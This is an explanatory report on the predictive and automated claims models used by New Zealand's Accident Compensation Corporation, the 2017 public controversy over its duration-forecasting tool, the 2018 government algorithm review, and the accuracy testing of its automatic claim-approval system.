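# Predictive claims models at New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation and the debate over government algorithms

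## What did ACC's claims models predict, and how did staff use them?

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is the state body that runs New Zealand's no-fault injury scheme. Since 1974 the scheme has compensated residents and visitors for accidental injuries, whoever caused them. It covers people both at work and outside it, and in return they give up the right to sue for compensation, according to a University of Auckland briefing. Levies on businesses, employees and vehicle owners fund the scheme, along with some tax money. ACC has used statistical models to help manage claims since at least 2004. One model, which predicted how long an injured person would stay on compensation, drew public criticism in September 2017. The next year, the government included ACC's tools in its first review of agency algorithms.

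A claim starts with a form called the ACC45, which a doctor or other treatment provider usually lodges. ACC's 2013 instructions for registration staff, *Lodging a manual claim*, required the form to include the claimant's name, address and date of birth, the date and a description of the accident, a diagnosis, the claimant's employment status and, where it applied, their capacity for work. Nearly all the information the models later used came from this form and the claimant's history with ACC.

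ACC first decides on cover, meaning whether the injury falls within the scheme. It accepts over 96% of the roughly two million claims it receives each year, according to ACC's *Claims approval technical summary*. Since September 2018, a separate system has accepted straightforward claims automatically. People with cover may then qualify for entitlements such as treatment, rehabilitation and, if they had paid work when the accident happened, weekly compensation for part of their lost earnings.

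ACC's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) recorded 1.98 million new claims and 79,648 new weekly compensation claims, or about one in 25. The longer and more complicated cases go to a case manager, who draws up a rehabilitation plan with the injured person, takes medical advice and approves services within set limits. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Accident Compensation Corporation* (2014) reported that about 1,700 case managers were looking after some 41,500 claimants in mid-2014.

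An insurer in this position wants to know early which claims will be long. At the time of that audit, ACC sorted its long claims partly by how long they had already lasted, and a claim was due to pass to a separate team after more than 912 days. If help in the first weeks affects recovery, that is late to identify who needed it. Other injury schemes have the same problem. A presentation published by the Australian Actuaries Institute describes a scheme in which 12,000 to 13,000 people a year screened as "low risk" but had very different outcomes. Its analysts wanted to forecast, 30 days after lodgement, how long each claim would last, so that the scheme could offer extra help to the people most likely to stay on it.

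ACC's own forecasting began with a program close to a reference table, the Medical Disability Advisor, which predicted time off work from the recovery times of other people with the same injury. Case managers had it in 2004, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Case Management at Branches*. The Otago Daily Times article *Privacy fears over ACC secret computer* reported that ACC had modelled risk since at least 2004, and that a contracted consultant built the model then in use in 2014 from historic claims. ACC came to call that model Expected Claims Outcome, or ECO.

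### One claim's route through the tools

Under the streaming rules that ACC issued to registration staff in March 2015, the next step for an accepted claim depended on whether the treatment provider had asked ACC for help on the claim form. If so, the claim went straight to people who would assess the claimant's needs, or to the office already managing another open claim for the same person. If not, the claim had to go through a "conversion probability threshold test".

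Conversion Probability was ACC's estimate of the chance that a new claim would need weekly compensation. Claims at or above a threshold went on to a needs assessment, and those below it went into a queue called "Actioned Cases". ACC's claims system, Eos, normally routed claims automatically. Staff who had to route one by hand opened an "Insights" tab on the claim record, where one dial showed the probability as a percentage and another, labelled "WC Days (0-182)", showed a score for duration. If the system had produced no score, a screening team looked at the claim.

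ACC did not apply the test to people without paid work, since they had no earnings to replace. It would start managing their claims when they or their provider asked. ACC's *Next Generation Case Management Post Implementation Review* later acknowledged that this approach had given priority to claimants who needed weekly compensation.

By mid-2018 the threshold was 30%, according to ACC's submission to the government review, which appears in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Assessment* (2018). The submission describes most of the tools twice in slightly different words, and its two descriptions of Conversion Probability differ in meaning. In one, the tool estimates whether a claim will need active management by a case manager, and anyone over the threshold gets a call. In the other, it estimates whether the claim will need weekly compensation, and a claim over the threshold goes on to ECO for a duration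 estimate. The same claims may well have led to both a call and a duration estimate. But needing a case manager is different from needing income replacement. Under the system that ACC later adopted, only 41% of actively managed claims received weekly compensation in the year to October 2021.

A 30% threshold is high against a base rate of one in 25, though the test applied only to earners, whose base rate was higher. Even so, if the probabilities were accurate, seven in ten of the people who scored exactly 30% would never have needed weekly compensation. That error rate is tolerable when the consequence is a phone call offering help, but it would be a poor basis for withholding money.

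With a score above 30%, the roofer would then have had a scripted telephone assessment. At this point, staff used the duration estimate to decide where to send the claim. *NGCM Engagement Model Decision Privacy Impact Assessment* (Ninow, 2019) describes these arrangements, which a newer routing system was about to replace. Most claims began in a short-term claims centre, which aimed to resolve them in under 70 days. If recovery looked likely to take a long time, ACC could send the claim directly to a local branch instead.

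The estimate stayed useful after that. Case managers could see the roofer's likely recovery time. In a New Zealand Herald investigation that the Otago Daily Times also ran, ACC said that they used it for "proactive management" and to introduce "interventions" where a recovery was not going as expected. A further program, the Rehabilitation Tracking Tool, found such cases for them. It combined the ECO estimate with information about the claimant and the injury, and listed claims that seemed to need more help, for instance because recovery was off track. On average the list held around 2,000 claims, ACC wrote in its submission to data.govt.nz. ACC described the tool as rule-based, a means of presenting "factual information about a claim". That is only partly right, because one of the ingredients was a prediction. Suppose ECO had given the roofer 40 days and payments were still going out on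 day 60: a rule comparing the two would be simple arithmetic, but it would inherit any error in the 40. (These figures are invented, and ACC's submission does not set out the actual rules.)

ACC also had a tool called Financial Impact of Decision, which few staff used. It helped case managers choose between kinds of assistance, mainly equipment that would make someone more independent and so reduce the cost of their care.

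It is harder to establish how much the duration estimate influenced case managers' daily work. ACC insisted in 2017 that the tool was not a performance indicator and that case managers had no individual duration targets, only local and regional ones. In its 2014 audit, the Office of the Auditor-General found that ACC expected managers of local offices to reduce the average number of days of weekly compensation paid in a claim's first year, and to maintain the proportions of claimants rehabilitated within 70 and 273 days. A case manager therefore saw an estimate of duration on the screen and worked in an office that ACC judged largely on duration. The lawyers and advocates who criticised the model in 2017 were worried about this combination.

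### Survival analysis

RNZ's *ACC accused of using model to get people off its books* (2017) reported that ACC called the tool a "survival analysis model" and had used it for three years. The term comes from medical statistics, where the event studied is often death. In ACC's model, the event is the end of weekly compensation, so claimants "survive" for as long as they receive it.

The central quantity is the survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), the probability that a claim's duration T is longer than t. It starts at 1, when everyone is on compensation, and falls as payments end. If every past claim had finished, an analyst could estimate it by counting, but some claims are still open when the data is extracted. Statisticians call these claims censored. The analyst knows only that such a claim has lasted at least a certain time, such as five weeks. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Predict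 Claim Duration* (2026), a study of claims in a work injury scheme, also deals with censored claims.

In an invented example, two of ten claims for the same injury end after two weeks, two after four weeks and one after eight. Of the five still open, two have only five weeks of data and three have twelve. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes each claim for as long as it is under observation.

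| Week (invented data) | Claims still open and under observation | Claims ending | Share continuing | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.45 |

Each figure in the last column is the figure above it multiplied by the share continuing in its own row. By this method, the chance of still being on compensation after eight weeks is 45%. If an analyst dropped the open claims, only the five finished ones would remain, with an average of four weeks and none longer than eight. Treating the open claims as if they had ended on the day the data was extracted would give 30%. Both shortcuts make recovery look faster than it is, so a case manager using such a forecast would find many ordinary recoveries "off track".

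The estimate depends on the assumption that censoring is uninformative, meaning that whether a claim stops being observed is unrelated to how much longer it will run. A cut-off date that applies to all claims usually satisfies this assumption.

To predict one person's time on compensation, an analyst lets the rate at which claims end vary with facts known at the start. A common form is the Cox model, h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where h₀(t) is a baseline rate at time t, the x's are characteristics such as age, and the β's are weights fitted to past claims. A negative weight on age would mean that older people's payments end at a slower rate, so their survival curve stays higher for longer. The area under a person's curve from day 0 to day 182 is the expected number of days on compensation within that period. ACC's dial also ran from 0 to 182 days, which would suit this kind of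 calculation, but neither of ACC's two 2017 statements about the tool includes an equation.

ACC payments can end because a person has recovered or because ACC has decided to stop them. Whatever statistical technique it uses, a model fitted to past payment periods therefore predicts how long someone will receive compensation, which is close to recovery time but not the same. ACC blurred the two when it wrote that modelling "can predict the time it will take someone to recover from injury", though it added that medical providers ultimately determine the timeframe.

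### What ACC disclosed about its own version

ACC put out its first statement, *We're using a predictive modelling tool to better support our clients, faster*, within a day or so of the first news reports. It gave three uses for the tool: working out whom to call, which type of case manager to assign, and how long to expect to manage the claim. Another statement, *How we use predictive analytics to improve our clients' experience*, responded to the coverage and linked to an external review. Both have the same list of factors:

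- diagnosis
- age
- delay in lodging the claim
- type of work, if relevant
- whether the person had sought treatment at a district health board, the bodies that then ran public hospitals
- injury history, such as several injuries to the same part of the body
- initial incapacity, as recorded on the claim form

The New Zealand Herald pointed out at the time that ACC had not said whether the list was complete. By 2019, according to Ninow, the model for expected time on weekly compensation also used occupation, hospital admission, the type of treatment provider, key words in the accident description and the total paid on earlier claims. A previous "sensitive claim", ACC's term for a claim arising from sexual abuse or assault, raised the expected time. The list may have omitted some of these factors, or ACC may have added them to the model after 2014.

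ACC said that it used neither ethnicity nor gender. Its 2018 submission allowed an exception where including them "would improve customer experience", and gave gender-specific equipment as an example. Ninow's assessment shows that two models did use gender in 2019. Being male lowered the predicted chance of needing social rehabilitation, which is help with daily living, and raised the predicted chance of a serious injury. The models for weekly compensation did not use gender. According to the same assessment, ACC chose generalised linear models, a family of weighted formulas whose workings staff can show to a claimant, over neural networks, and put transparency ahead of statistical strength. This choice concerned the 2019 models, so it does not establish how the consultant built ECO in 2014.

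ACC gave conflicting accounts of the data behind the model. Its first statement says that the consultant's model was based on 364,000 claims lodged between April 2007 and May 2013, but also that the data covers claims lodged "after April 2009". The other statement gives the April 2009 date but not the 364,000 figure, which Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at the University of Otago, used in RNZ's *Computer decision-making 'a real risk'* (2017). Analysts may have refitted the model on newer claims during the 2016 and 2017 updates, or one of the dates may be a mistake. ACC did not explain the discrepancy. The 364,000 claims are also a fraction of those ACC received over those six years, so someone must have chosen which ones to include.

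ACC's two statements also disagree about the model's reviews. The first dates the last external review to 2014, and the other to 2013. An outside reviewer could have examined a version in late 2013, after the data ended in May and before staff began using the model in 2014, but that is a guess. The first statement lists updates in 2016 and 2017, which the other calls "calibration assessments". A calibration assessment compares predictions with outcomes, for instance by checking whether people with a forecast of 60 days averaged about 60, while an update changes the model. Neither statement names the external reviewer or gives a figure for the size of the model's errors, overall or for any group of claimants. ACC told the 2018 review that it checked ECO against real outcomes every year. Without the results, outsiders have only ACC's word that the checks took place and can tell little about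 how accurate the forecasts were.

ACC also mentioned the Innovation and Excellence Award that the software company FINEOS gave it in 2015 for the predictive tool. FINEOS was one of ACC's suppliers, and more than 2,000 ACC employees used its software to manage claims (*ACC Wins Technology Innovation & Excellence Award*, 2015).

### Did claimants benefit?

ACC based its case for the tool on two changes, which its 2018 submission listed under the words "Since ACC started using the ECO tool". The share of satisfied clients rose from 68% in June 2013 to 78% by September 2017. The average time ACC took to set up weekly compensation was 11 days in June 2014 and later fell to seven. Both are before-and-after figures with no comparison group.

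The satisfaction figure is the weaker of the two. Its baseline predates the 2014 model, so some of the rise may have happened before any case manager saw an ECO estimate. Scoop's *ACC posts strong financial performance* also dates the 78% to 30 June 2017, three months earlier than the submission does. ACC changed the survey just after the baseline, enlarging the sample to 3,000 from the quarter beginning in July 2013. It was also trying to improve customer satisfaction in other ways at the same time. The Office of the Auditor-General described a set of service projects launched in 2013, a new chief customer officer, better letters and forms, and specialist training for case managers, any of which could have raised satisfaction. The published percentage also covers clients in general, most of whom never needed weekly compensation.

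The payment figure is better evidence. Its baseline falls in the right year, and the model could plausibly have sped up payments, because ACC can collect earnings details sooner if it rings people instead of waiting for them to ring. ACC also got faster while its workload grew. Figures that ACC (2017) released under an information request show that the number of people receiving weekly compensation for part of a year rose by a quarter, from 77,973 in 2013/14 to 97,680 in 2016/17. However, the improvement was gradual. ACC's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) gives an average of 8.3 days after a 10% reduction, which implies a little over nine days the year before, and ACC reached seven in 2016/17. A slow decline could come from staff learning to use the model, or from steady improvement in how ACC processed payments.

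Neither number measures time on compensation, which is what ECO predicted and where the record is flat. In 2013/14, 67.8% of clients returned to work within ten weeks, down from 70.3% the year before, according to an annual report summary on Scoop. The rounded counts in ACC's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) give rates of about 66% for 2014 (39,000 returns against 59,000 new weekly compensation claims) and 65% for 2019 (55,000 against 84,000). Rates improved in 2016/17, but a year later ACC's *Financial Condition Report 2018* (2018) warned that average weekly compensation days were "tracking behind projections". These totals show no sign that the tool shortened claims, which is disappointing if the aim was faster recovery, but mildly reassuring to anyone who feared ACC would use it to push people back to work. Either effect could easily have occurred in a small group, such as the 2,000 claims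 on the tracking list, without showing in the totals.

ACC could have tested the tool's effect by introducing it in some offices before others and comparing the results. It had no such figures, and explained in its submission to data.govt.nz that because staff always interpreted the output, "we do not attempt to isolate the specific impact of algorithms".

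## What did critics object to in 2017, and what did the 2018 government review establish?

ACC had mentioned predictive analytics in its annual reports but had not published how ECO worked when the New Zealand Herald began asking in 2017. The Herald's investigation, which the Otago Daily Times also ran, described a "secret computer model" that used thousands of claimants' private information without their knowledge. ACC would not release details, did not answer questions about whether anyone had checked the model for bias, and could not say what ethical guidance staff had for using the predictions. It also had a poor record on privacy, having sent details of 9,000 claims to the wrong person in 2012.

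The story broke in mid-September, about a week before a general election. Labour's leader, Jacinda Ardern, told the New Zealand Herald that it would have been "wise" for ACC to take the project to the Privacy Commissioner, and accused the National government of trying to reduce ACC's services. The Green Party wanted the model open to scrutiny to avoid bias. Both parties and Acclaim Otago, an advocacy group for injured people, said ACC needed independent oversight.

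Michael Woodhouse, the minister responsible for ACC, replied that it would be "irresponsible" not to learn from earlier claims. For example, he said, past claims would lead ACC to expect a builder with a sprained wrist to return to work in six to eight weeks. But in an interview with the New Zealand Herald that afternoon, he denied that the system predicted anything. He said it looked back at what had happened to people with the same conditions, which he would call "historical analytics". This distinction was a quibble, because forecasts of this kind always come from past cases, his builder example was a prediction, and ACC itself called the tool "predictive modelling".

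Woodhouse also said that the tool did not inform decisions, but then said that knowing a claimant's age "guides good decision-making by case managers". Asked to confirm which factors the model used, he answered, "What does it matter?" He thought they might include ethnicity and gender, but ACC later denied that it used either. He did not know exactly how the model worked or whether it had been through ethical review.

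ACC published its first statement that night and told RNZ that it would post all the information about the model, including every variable, by early the following week. On 23 September, three University of Otago researchers were still calling the details "sketchy". James Maclaurin, a philosopher, Alistair Knott, the computer scientist, and Colin Gavaghan, a lawyer, worked together on a project about artificial intelligence and the law. In their statement on Scoop, *ACC's computer-aided decision-making questioned*, they asked how accurate the tool was, whether ACC could explain it well enough for clients to appeal, whether it distorted ACC's objectives, and whether ACC was "passing the buck" to a machine. Their other two questions were about discrimination and staff training. They acknowledged that ACC might have dealt with all this internally, and asked it to give a public account.

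ACC conceded in its second statement that "we should be doing a better job at explaining" its use of data. It gave fuller answers in early 2018, after a request under the Official Information Act. ACC spokesman James Funnell said in the Otago Daily Times article *Disquiet still around ACC's use of tool* that he was "quite concerned at the erroneous assumptions" behind the researchers' questions.

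### The objections and ACC's replies

The critics' strongest evidence concerned privacy. The New Zealand Herald reported that the privacy notice on ACC's claim form mentioned a claims database but not predictive modelling. ACC pointed to the notice in reply, and Woodhouse and ACC's chief customer officer, Mike Tully, added that the data was anonymised. That is a reasonable answer about the old claims used to build the model, but it does not cover ACC's later step of running a named person's details through the model and showing the result to that person's case manager. Still, nobody established that ACC had broken the law. Warren Forster, a lawyer who specialised in ACC cases and spoke for Acclaim Otago, doubted that claimants had consented, but acknowledged that there might be forms he had not seen. The Privacy Commissioner, John Edwards, said he would not automatically be concerned about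 an algorithm at ACC, but that it should be highly transparent and staff should not rely on it too much.

The risk of discrimination was harder to assess. Forster feared that ACC would treat people with the same injury very differently because of their risk scores. The tool was partly meant to do this. If a 60-year-old usually takes longer than a 20-year-old to recover from the same fracture, a forecast that ignores age will be wrong for both. ACC openly listed age as a factor. Whether this harms anyone depends on how staff use the forecast. A long forecast might lead them to offer help early, but one that is too short might make a normal recovery look slow.

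ACC said that it left out ethnicity and gender, but other facts can stand in for them. Occupation could indicate gender, for example, because men and women often do different jobs. The Otago researchers saw a "real risk" of unfair discrimination and argued that removing this kind of bias would necessarily make the predictions less accurate. Funnell replied that testing had found "negligible gender/ethnicity bias" in the results. This was more than ACC had said in 2017, but he did not describe the test, and "bias" has several meanings. A model could be equally accurate for two groups and still forecast longer claims for one of them. Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, later warned that it may be impossible to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The critics had no evidence of bias in ECO, and drew their examples from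 other systems, such as an American sentencing tool.

Forster worried mainly about targets. "Targets combined with predictions could drive unlawful and unethical behaviour," he said, such as moving people off the scheme while they still needed help. John Miller, another ACC lawyer, told RNZ that he had too often seen ACC staff suddenly cut people off, and that he feared a computer system more. ACC confirmed that it had local and regional duration targets, but the critics did not identify any claimant who had lost payments because of a forecast.

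ACC said that sending people back to work before they had recovered was "definitely not the way we do things here". In 2018 Funnell added that ACC did not use the tool to decide how long anyone received weekly compensation. That rules out a formal decision based on the forecast, but a case manager could still press for a return to work after seeing that a claim had passed its expected end. Maclaurin raised a more serious possibility, that ACC might decline applicants with long predicted treatment times. There was little to support this, since ACC's routing rules applied the forecasts only after it had accepted a claim. He acknowledged his uncertainty, telling Newstalk ZB for *ACC told to front up on computer model* (2017) that the tool "might really be a cost-saving device" but "we don't know".

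The researchers pointed out that predictive tools are easy to evaluate, and asked ACC to publish how it had tested this one and on what data. Neither of ACC's 2017 statements had given an error rate. Funnell said that about 80% of the predictions made by ECO's predecessor, the Medical Disability Advisor, which drew on American insurance and health data, were inaccurate. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many days off a forecast had to be to count as inaccurate, and he gave no comparable figure for ECO.

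Funnell said the 364,000 claims behind the model were all the claims with weekly compensation payments from the previous seven years. The data therefore probably began in April 2007, not April 2009. Spread over April 2007 to May 2013, the claims average about 59,000 a year, in line with the number of new weekly compensation claims in 2014, while a 2009 start would give nearly 90,000 a year. These claims suited a forecast of duration, but they could not by themselves have trained a model to estimate Conversion Probability, because they covered only people who had received payments.

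Funnell answered the question of how to challenge a prediction by saying that ACC did not use the tools to decide cover or entitlements, which implied that there was nothing to appeal. But a claimant whose forecast was wrong could still receive unwanted attention or miss an offer of help. ACC told the government review in 2018 that clients could ask how the model had used their personal information. This was an improvement on the secrecy of the year before, though ACC did not describe any way for clients to have a forecast corrected.

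### The Algorithm Assessment Report

By May 2018 Labour and the Greens were in government. In the New Zealand Government's *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (2018), the digital services minister, Clare Curran, and the statistics minister, James Shaw, announced a project on how agencies used algorithms to analyse people's data. They gave the work to the Government Chief Data Steward and the Government Chief Digital Officer. The resulting report, Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018), came out on 25 October, according to Open Government Partnership New Zealand's *National Action Plan 2018-2020*.

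The officials sent 14 agencies a standard set of questions in June and July and summarised the answers. They focused mainly on operational algorithms, meaning analytical processes that make, or "materially inform", decisions with significant effects on people. ACC classed ECO as one, which is hard to reconcile with Woodhouse's claim that it did not inform decisions. ACC described its upcoming system for automatic claim approval under "business rules", a category for simple rules written by people. Stats NZ listed that system as an operational algorithm, which is a better fit because it is based on statistical models.

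The main text has four paragraphs on ACC, which explain that it used past claims to understand clients' support needs and to help those who needed more support "return to independence", and that it was running pilot projects on waste and fraud. They do not mention the 2017 dispute. They were also slightly out of date, describing manual review as the current process for all claims when automatic approval had begun in September.

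An appendix lists seven ACC tools, each in a sentence or two. ACC's full submission, which data.govt.nz published, is much more informative, but it looks like two unmerged drafts. Stats NZ seems to have worked mostly from the second draft.

| Tool | First description in ACC's submission | Second description in ACC's submission | Stats NZ's appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion Probability | Chance of needing a case manager | Chance of needing weekly compensation | Chance of needing weekly compensation |
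| ECO | Likely period of weekly compensation; not a staff performance indicator, "nor is it used to expedite a client's recovery plan" | Likely period of weekly compensation; not a staff performance indicator | Finds clients likely to need more than payment for treatment |
| Financial Impact of Decision | Best type of assistance for the client's situation | Best type of assistance for clients with high needs | Best type of assistance for clients with high needs |
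| Online support recommendations | Already available | Planned | Planned |

The appendix's entry for ECO doesn't mention that it predicted how long someone would stay on compensation, the one thing that had made it controversial. The entry also omits ACC's denial that it used ECO to speed up recovery plans. ACC may have dropped the denial because someone thought it went too far, or it may have got lost between drafts. The denial does fit awkwardly with the rest of the submission, because the Rehabilitation Tracking Tool used ECO's estimates to find people whose recovery was "off track", and the usual reason for giving those people more help is to get them better sooner.

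Stats NZ's summary of the fraud work also left out whom the pilots examined. ACC wrote in its submission that they looked at treatment providers, and that one pilot found physiotherapists with unusual invoicing patterns. Stats NZ mentioned only "cases for further investigation", which could easily make readers think ACC was using algorithms to look for dishonest claimants.

In the same submission to data.govt.nz, ACC gave its broadest assurance, that none of the algorithms it used or planned to use could "generate an adverse decision" about anyone. This is believable if it means that a person always made the final decision, but a model can still contribute to an adverse decision by drawing a case manager's attention to a claim. It can also do harm by failing to flag someone. Claimants who scored just below the 30% threshold for Conversion Probability did not get a call, although nearly three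 in ten of them would go on to need weekly compensation if the scores were accurate. Gavaghan and colleagues later made the general point that algorithms for offering help need as much scrutiny as those for imposing penalties, because an inaccurate one will miss people who need the help.

ACC also wrote that it avoided "black boxes" when developing models, so that it could show clients how a model worked and what it had done with their information. It expected its future fraud system to include machine learning, but said it did not intend to use such techniques in any automated process or decision that could harm a client. The questionnaire also asked whether anyone had challenged a decision that involved an algorithm. The Department of Corrections reported legal challenges to its reoffending score and a tribunal hearing in 2004. ACC replied that people regularly asked it about ECO, but did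 not say whether anyone had challenged a decision.

### What the review found, and what it left untested

Stats NZ found that three-quarters of the 14 agencies described their operational algorithms online. The descriptions ranged from plain English to highly technical, and people often had to know what they were looking for to find them. Few agencies reported regularly reviewing algorithms already in use, but ACC said it checked ECO every year. None of the agencies mentioned consulting the people their algorithms affected.

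Stats NZ's main reassurance was that people reviewed and made almost all significant decisions. It also wrote that no agency had described making a significant negative decision automatically. Two pages later, however, it described an automated decision that does go against people. Inland Revenue could automatically deduct money from someone's bank account or wages, for instance to cover unpaid child support, though it had legal authority to do this and first gave people a chance to settle the matter.

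Stats NZ made several recommendations that applied to ACC. It suggested that agencies explain clearly how algorithms inform significant decisions, and consider publishing more technical detail, including computer code. It also suggested regular formal reviews to check for unintended harm, and a way for the people affected, particularly Māori, to have a say during development. It proposed a centre of excellence and access to experts outside government. None of the recommendations were binding, and most were worded as "consideration should be given".

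The review did not test whether any of the algorithms worked. Stats NZ relied on what agencies reported about themselves, published no error rates for ACC's tools, and left "a more detailed review of current algorithms" to a possible later phase. Yet Stats NZ opened the summary by stating that all the algorithms belonged to policies that "deliver clear public benefit". The body of the report says only that the policies "are intended to" deliver some benefit. For ECO, ACC had offered only before-and-after figures on satisfaction and payment times.

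The Otago researchers welcomed the review but pointed out its limits. In Scoop's *Stock-take of AI in government a great start*, Maclaurin said that a list is very different from an audit. He found almost nothing in the review about accuracy, or about whether the pattern of errors differed between groups. The researchers also noted that Stats NZ had concentrated on explaining how systems work in general, whereas someone who wants to appeal needs to know how a system reached a particular result. Their colleague John Zerilli asked whether human oversight meant vetting the design, monitoring the system, or assessing every decision. He warned that people can come to depend on a machine's recommendations, and that having a human involved may then be false reassurance.

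### The proposal for a regulator

In May 2019 the same group, Gavaghan and colleagues, called for an independent regulator of government algorithms. They argued that legal rights were not enough, because people often do not know that an algorithm has affected them or cannot afford to challenge it, and no individual can see how it treats whole groups. They also warned that relying on human oversight could become a "regulatory placebo". As one remedy, they suggested that staff make their own judgement before looking at the algorithm's output. At ACC, that would have meant hiding the duration estimate until the case manager had formed a view.

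Under the proposal, an agency would first assess a new algorithm, or a new use of an existing one, for accuracy, privacy, human rights and transparency. It would send the results to the regulator, which could ask for more information, set conditions or, rarely, refuse permission. Agencies would report back every one or three years. The regulator would keep a register and publish each model's inputs and outputs, except where that would help people game the system. If the regulator had existed in 2014, ACC would have had to give it an accuracy rating for ECO, and the public could have seen the full list of factors the model used.

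The legal scholar Chris Reed had argued that it was too early to regulate artificial intelligence, because a regulator needs to know the risks first. Gavaghan and colleagues replied that the risks of government prediction tools were already fairly well known, which seems right, since New Zealand had used such tools in its prisons for two decades. A House of Lords committee in Britain had preferred to leave regulation to existing regulators. In New Zealand, agencies would then have dealt separately with bodies such as the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission, and the researchers doubted that either had the capacity or the technical expertise. They were open to giving the role to an existing body if it had the resources. They also accepted that a regulator is less accountable than an elected parliament, and suggested limiting its powers and requiring it to consult.

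David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, thought they had not gone far enough. He said in the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence* that they had understated the risks, and that checking an algorithm against a set of rules could not show whether it was any good. He wanted a regulator more like a medicines agency, which would require independent studies, monitor the results and be able to stop an algorithm being used. ACC would have had to do far more under such a regulator, as it had never tried to separate ECO's effects from those of everything else it was doing.

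Ministers had not yet decided how to respond. The following month, officials gave Shaw a set of options in Stats NZ's *Responding to the Algorithm Assessment report* (2019). In 2020 the government introduced the Algorithm Charter, in which agencies make their own commitments about how they use algorithms.

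## How does automatic claim approval work, and how well has it performed?

ACC's forecasting tools gave staff information and left the decisions to them. But the Cover Decision Service, which ACC launched in September 2018, accepts most claims by itself. Nicholson Consulting, a statistics firm, helped build it. *Algorithm automates ACC's claims process* (McBeth, 2019) reports that Ernestynne Walsh, one of the firm's data scientists, described the service to a conference as "automated decision making without a human looking over the decision".

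Until then, staff had registered every claim by hand. ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) describes about 69 people in Dunedin and Hamilton handling some 8,000 claims a day. A complete form took them about 30 seconds for a non-work injury and two and a half minutes for a work injury. Of the 2.1 million claims received in 2016/17, 1.8 million needed nothing more from ACC after the cover decision.

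### From claim form to decision

Business rules use injury codes and key words to identify eight types of specialist claim, including sensitive claims, hearing loss, treatment injuries and deaths. Together, the eight types make up about 5% of new claims. They go to specialist teams whatever the models predict. Under a 2020 policy that ACC released with *Your Official Information Act request* (2023), the models still score these claims in case the rules change.

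For the other claims, the Probability of Accept model scores each of the diagnoses on the form, of which there can be up to ten. A diagnosis that scores above a set threshold qualifies for automatic acceptance, and one that scores well below it goes to staff. If the score is just below the threshold, a second model estimates the claim's complexity, which in practice means its likely cost, using information such as the diagnosis, time off work, earner status and past payments. The system accepts the claims with a low estimated cost and refers the rest to staff.

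A final set of rules combines the results. In its technical summary, ACC (2018) gives the example of a form that lists both an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning. The model would probably recommend accepting the sprain and referring the poisoning, and the rules would send the whole claim to staff. The system can only accept a claim or refer it, so it cannot decline one.

Because of the complexity model, ACC accepts some claims it might have declined after a closer look. The *Privacy Impact Assessment* describes these as marginal claims that are cheaper to accept than to investigate. That is a sensible way to spend levy money, but it is hard to reconcile with the public assurance in ACC's *Claims approval process* that "how we make cover decisions for claims remains unchanged".

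### The Probability of Accept model

This model is a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the chance of one of two outcomes. It adds up a score, z, and converts it into a probability, p:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a fact about the claim, and each β is that fact's weight in the model, based on past decisions. ACC keeps the weights in look-up tables, so the system only has to look up a number for each fact and add the numbers together. With invented weights, an ankle sprain lodged the day after the accident might score 5.8, which converts to a probability of 99.7%. If the accident description contained a word often found on declined claims, the score might fall by 2, which would lower the probability to 97.8%.

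The model estimates the chance that ACC would accept a claim, which is different from the chance that the claim meets the legal test. The *Privacy Impact Assessment* says the model "predicts organisation behaviour rather than the behaviour of the client". If staff often wrongly declined claims for some kind of injury, the model would learn to refer similar claims to staff, who might well decline them too.

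ACC built its models from 12 million anonymised claims lodged between 2010 and 2016. It used the latest cover decision on each claim, since ACC can revise its decisions as medical information arrives. Only 4% of the claims were declined, so the analysts gave the model more declines to learn from by oversampling them to 15% of a working set of about two million records. Oversampling declines also makes acceptance look rarer than it is, so the predicted probabilities of acceptance will be too low unless someone corrects them, though the ranking of claims should barely change. The analysts used 70% of the records to build the model, 20% to tune it and 10% for a final test.

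Diagnosis matters more than all the other variables combined. Each of the more than 80,000 diagnosis codes has its own weight. The analysts set the weight to −1234.5 for any diagnosis that ACC had seen fewer than 30 times or accepted fewer than 20 times. Nothing else on the form can offset that weight, so those claims always go to staff.

Five other factors have roughly equal influence: the treatment provider's past acceptance rate, the time since ACC last declined a claim from the same person, the delay in lodging the claim, the location of the accident, and key words in the description. Age has the least influence. The predicted chance of acceptance is lowest at age 20, and ACC noted that many declined claims from people aged 18 to 24 involved self-harm, alcohol or poisoning.

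As with its 2019 models, ACC gave up a little accuracy here so that staff could see exactly which facts lowered a score. ACC promised claimants an explanation that included the variables, their weights and the final scores. But it advised staff to consider refusing requests for a provider's history of declined claims, because releasing it could harm the provider's business. A claimant whose claim went to staff because of their doctor's poor record might therefore never see that record.

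### How accurate was it in testing?

ACC reported a "ROC score" of 95.26%. This usually means that, given one accepted and one declined claim chosen at random, the model would score the accepted one higher about 95 times in 100. It is different from an accuracy rate, which would be a poor guide here because a system that accepted every claim would be right about 96% of the time.

The number of mistakes depends on the threshold. ACC tested several thresholds on a tenth of the claims lodged in the second half of 2016. The last column below, calculated from ACC's counts, gives the rate of mistakes among only the diagnoses added at each new threshold.

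| Share of diagnoses accepted automatically | Score needed | Diagnoses accepted | Later declined | Declined, as share of all accepted | Declined, as share of those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.71% | 64,199 | 60 | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 60% | 99.60% | 77,039 | 87 | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| 70% | 99.43% | 89,879 | 132 | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| 80% | 99.09% | 102,718 | 218 | 0.21% | 0.67% |
| 90% | 97.73% | 115,558 | 409 | 0.35% | 1.49% |

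Raising the setting from 80% to 90% adds 12,840 automatically approved diagnoses, of which ACC later declined 191, or about 1.5%. These make up nearly half of all the later declines. The overall rate is only 0.35% because it also includes more than 100,000 safer cases. The invented sprain claim with the suspicious word, which scored 97.8%, would be automatically approved at the 90% setting but not at 80%.

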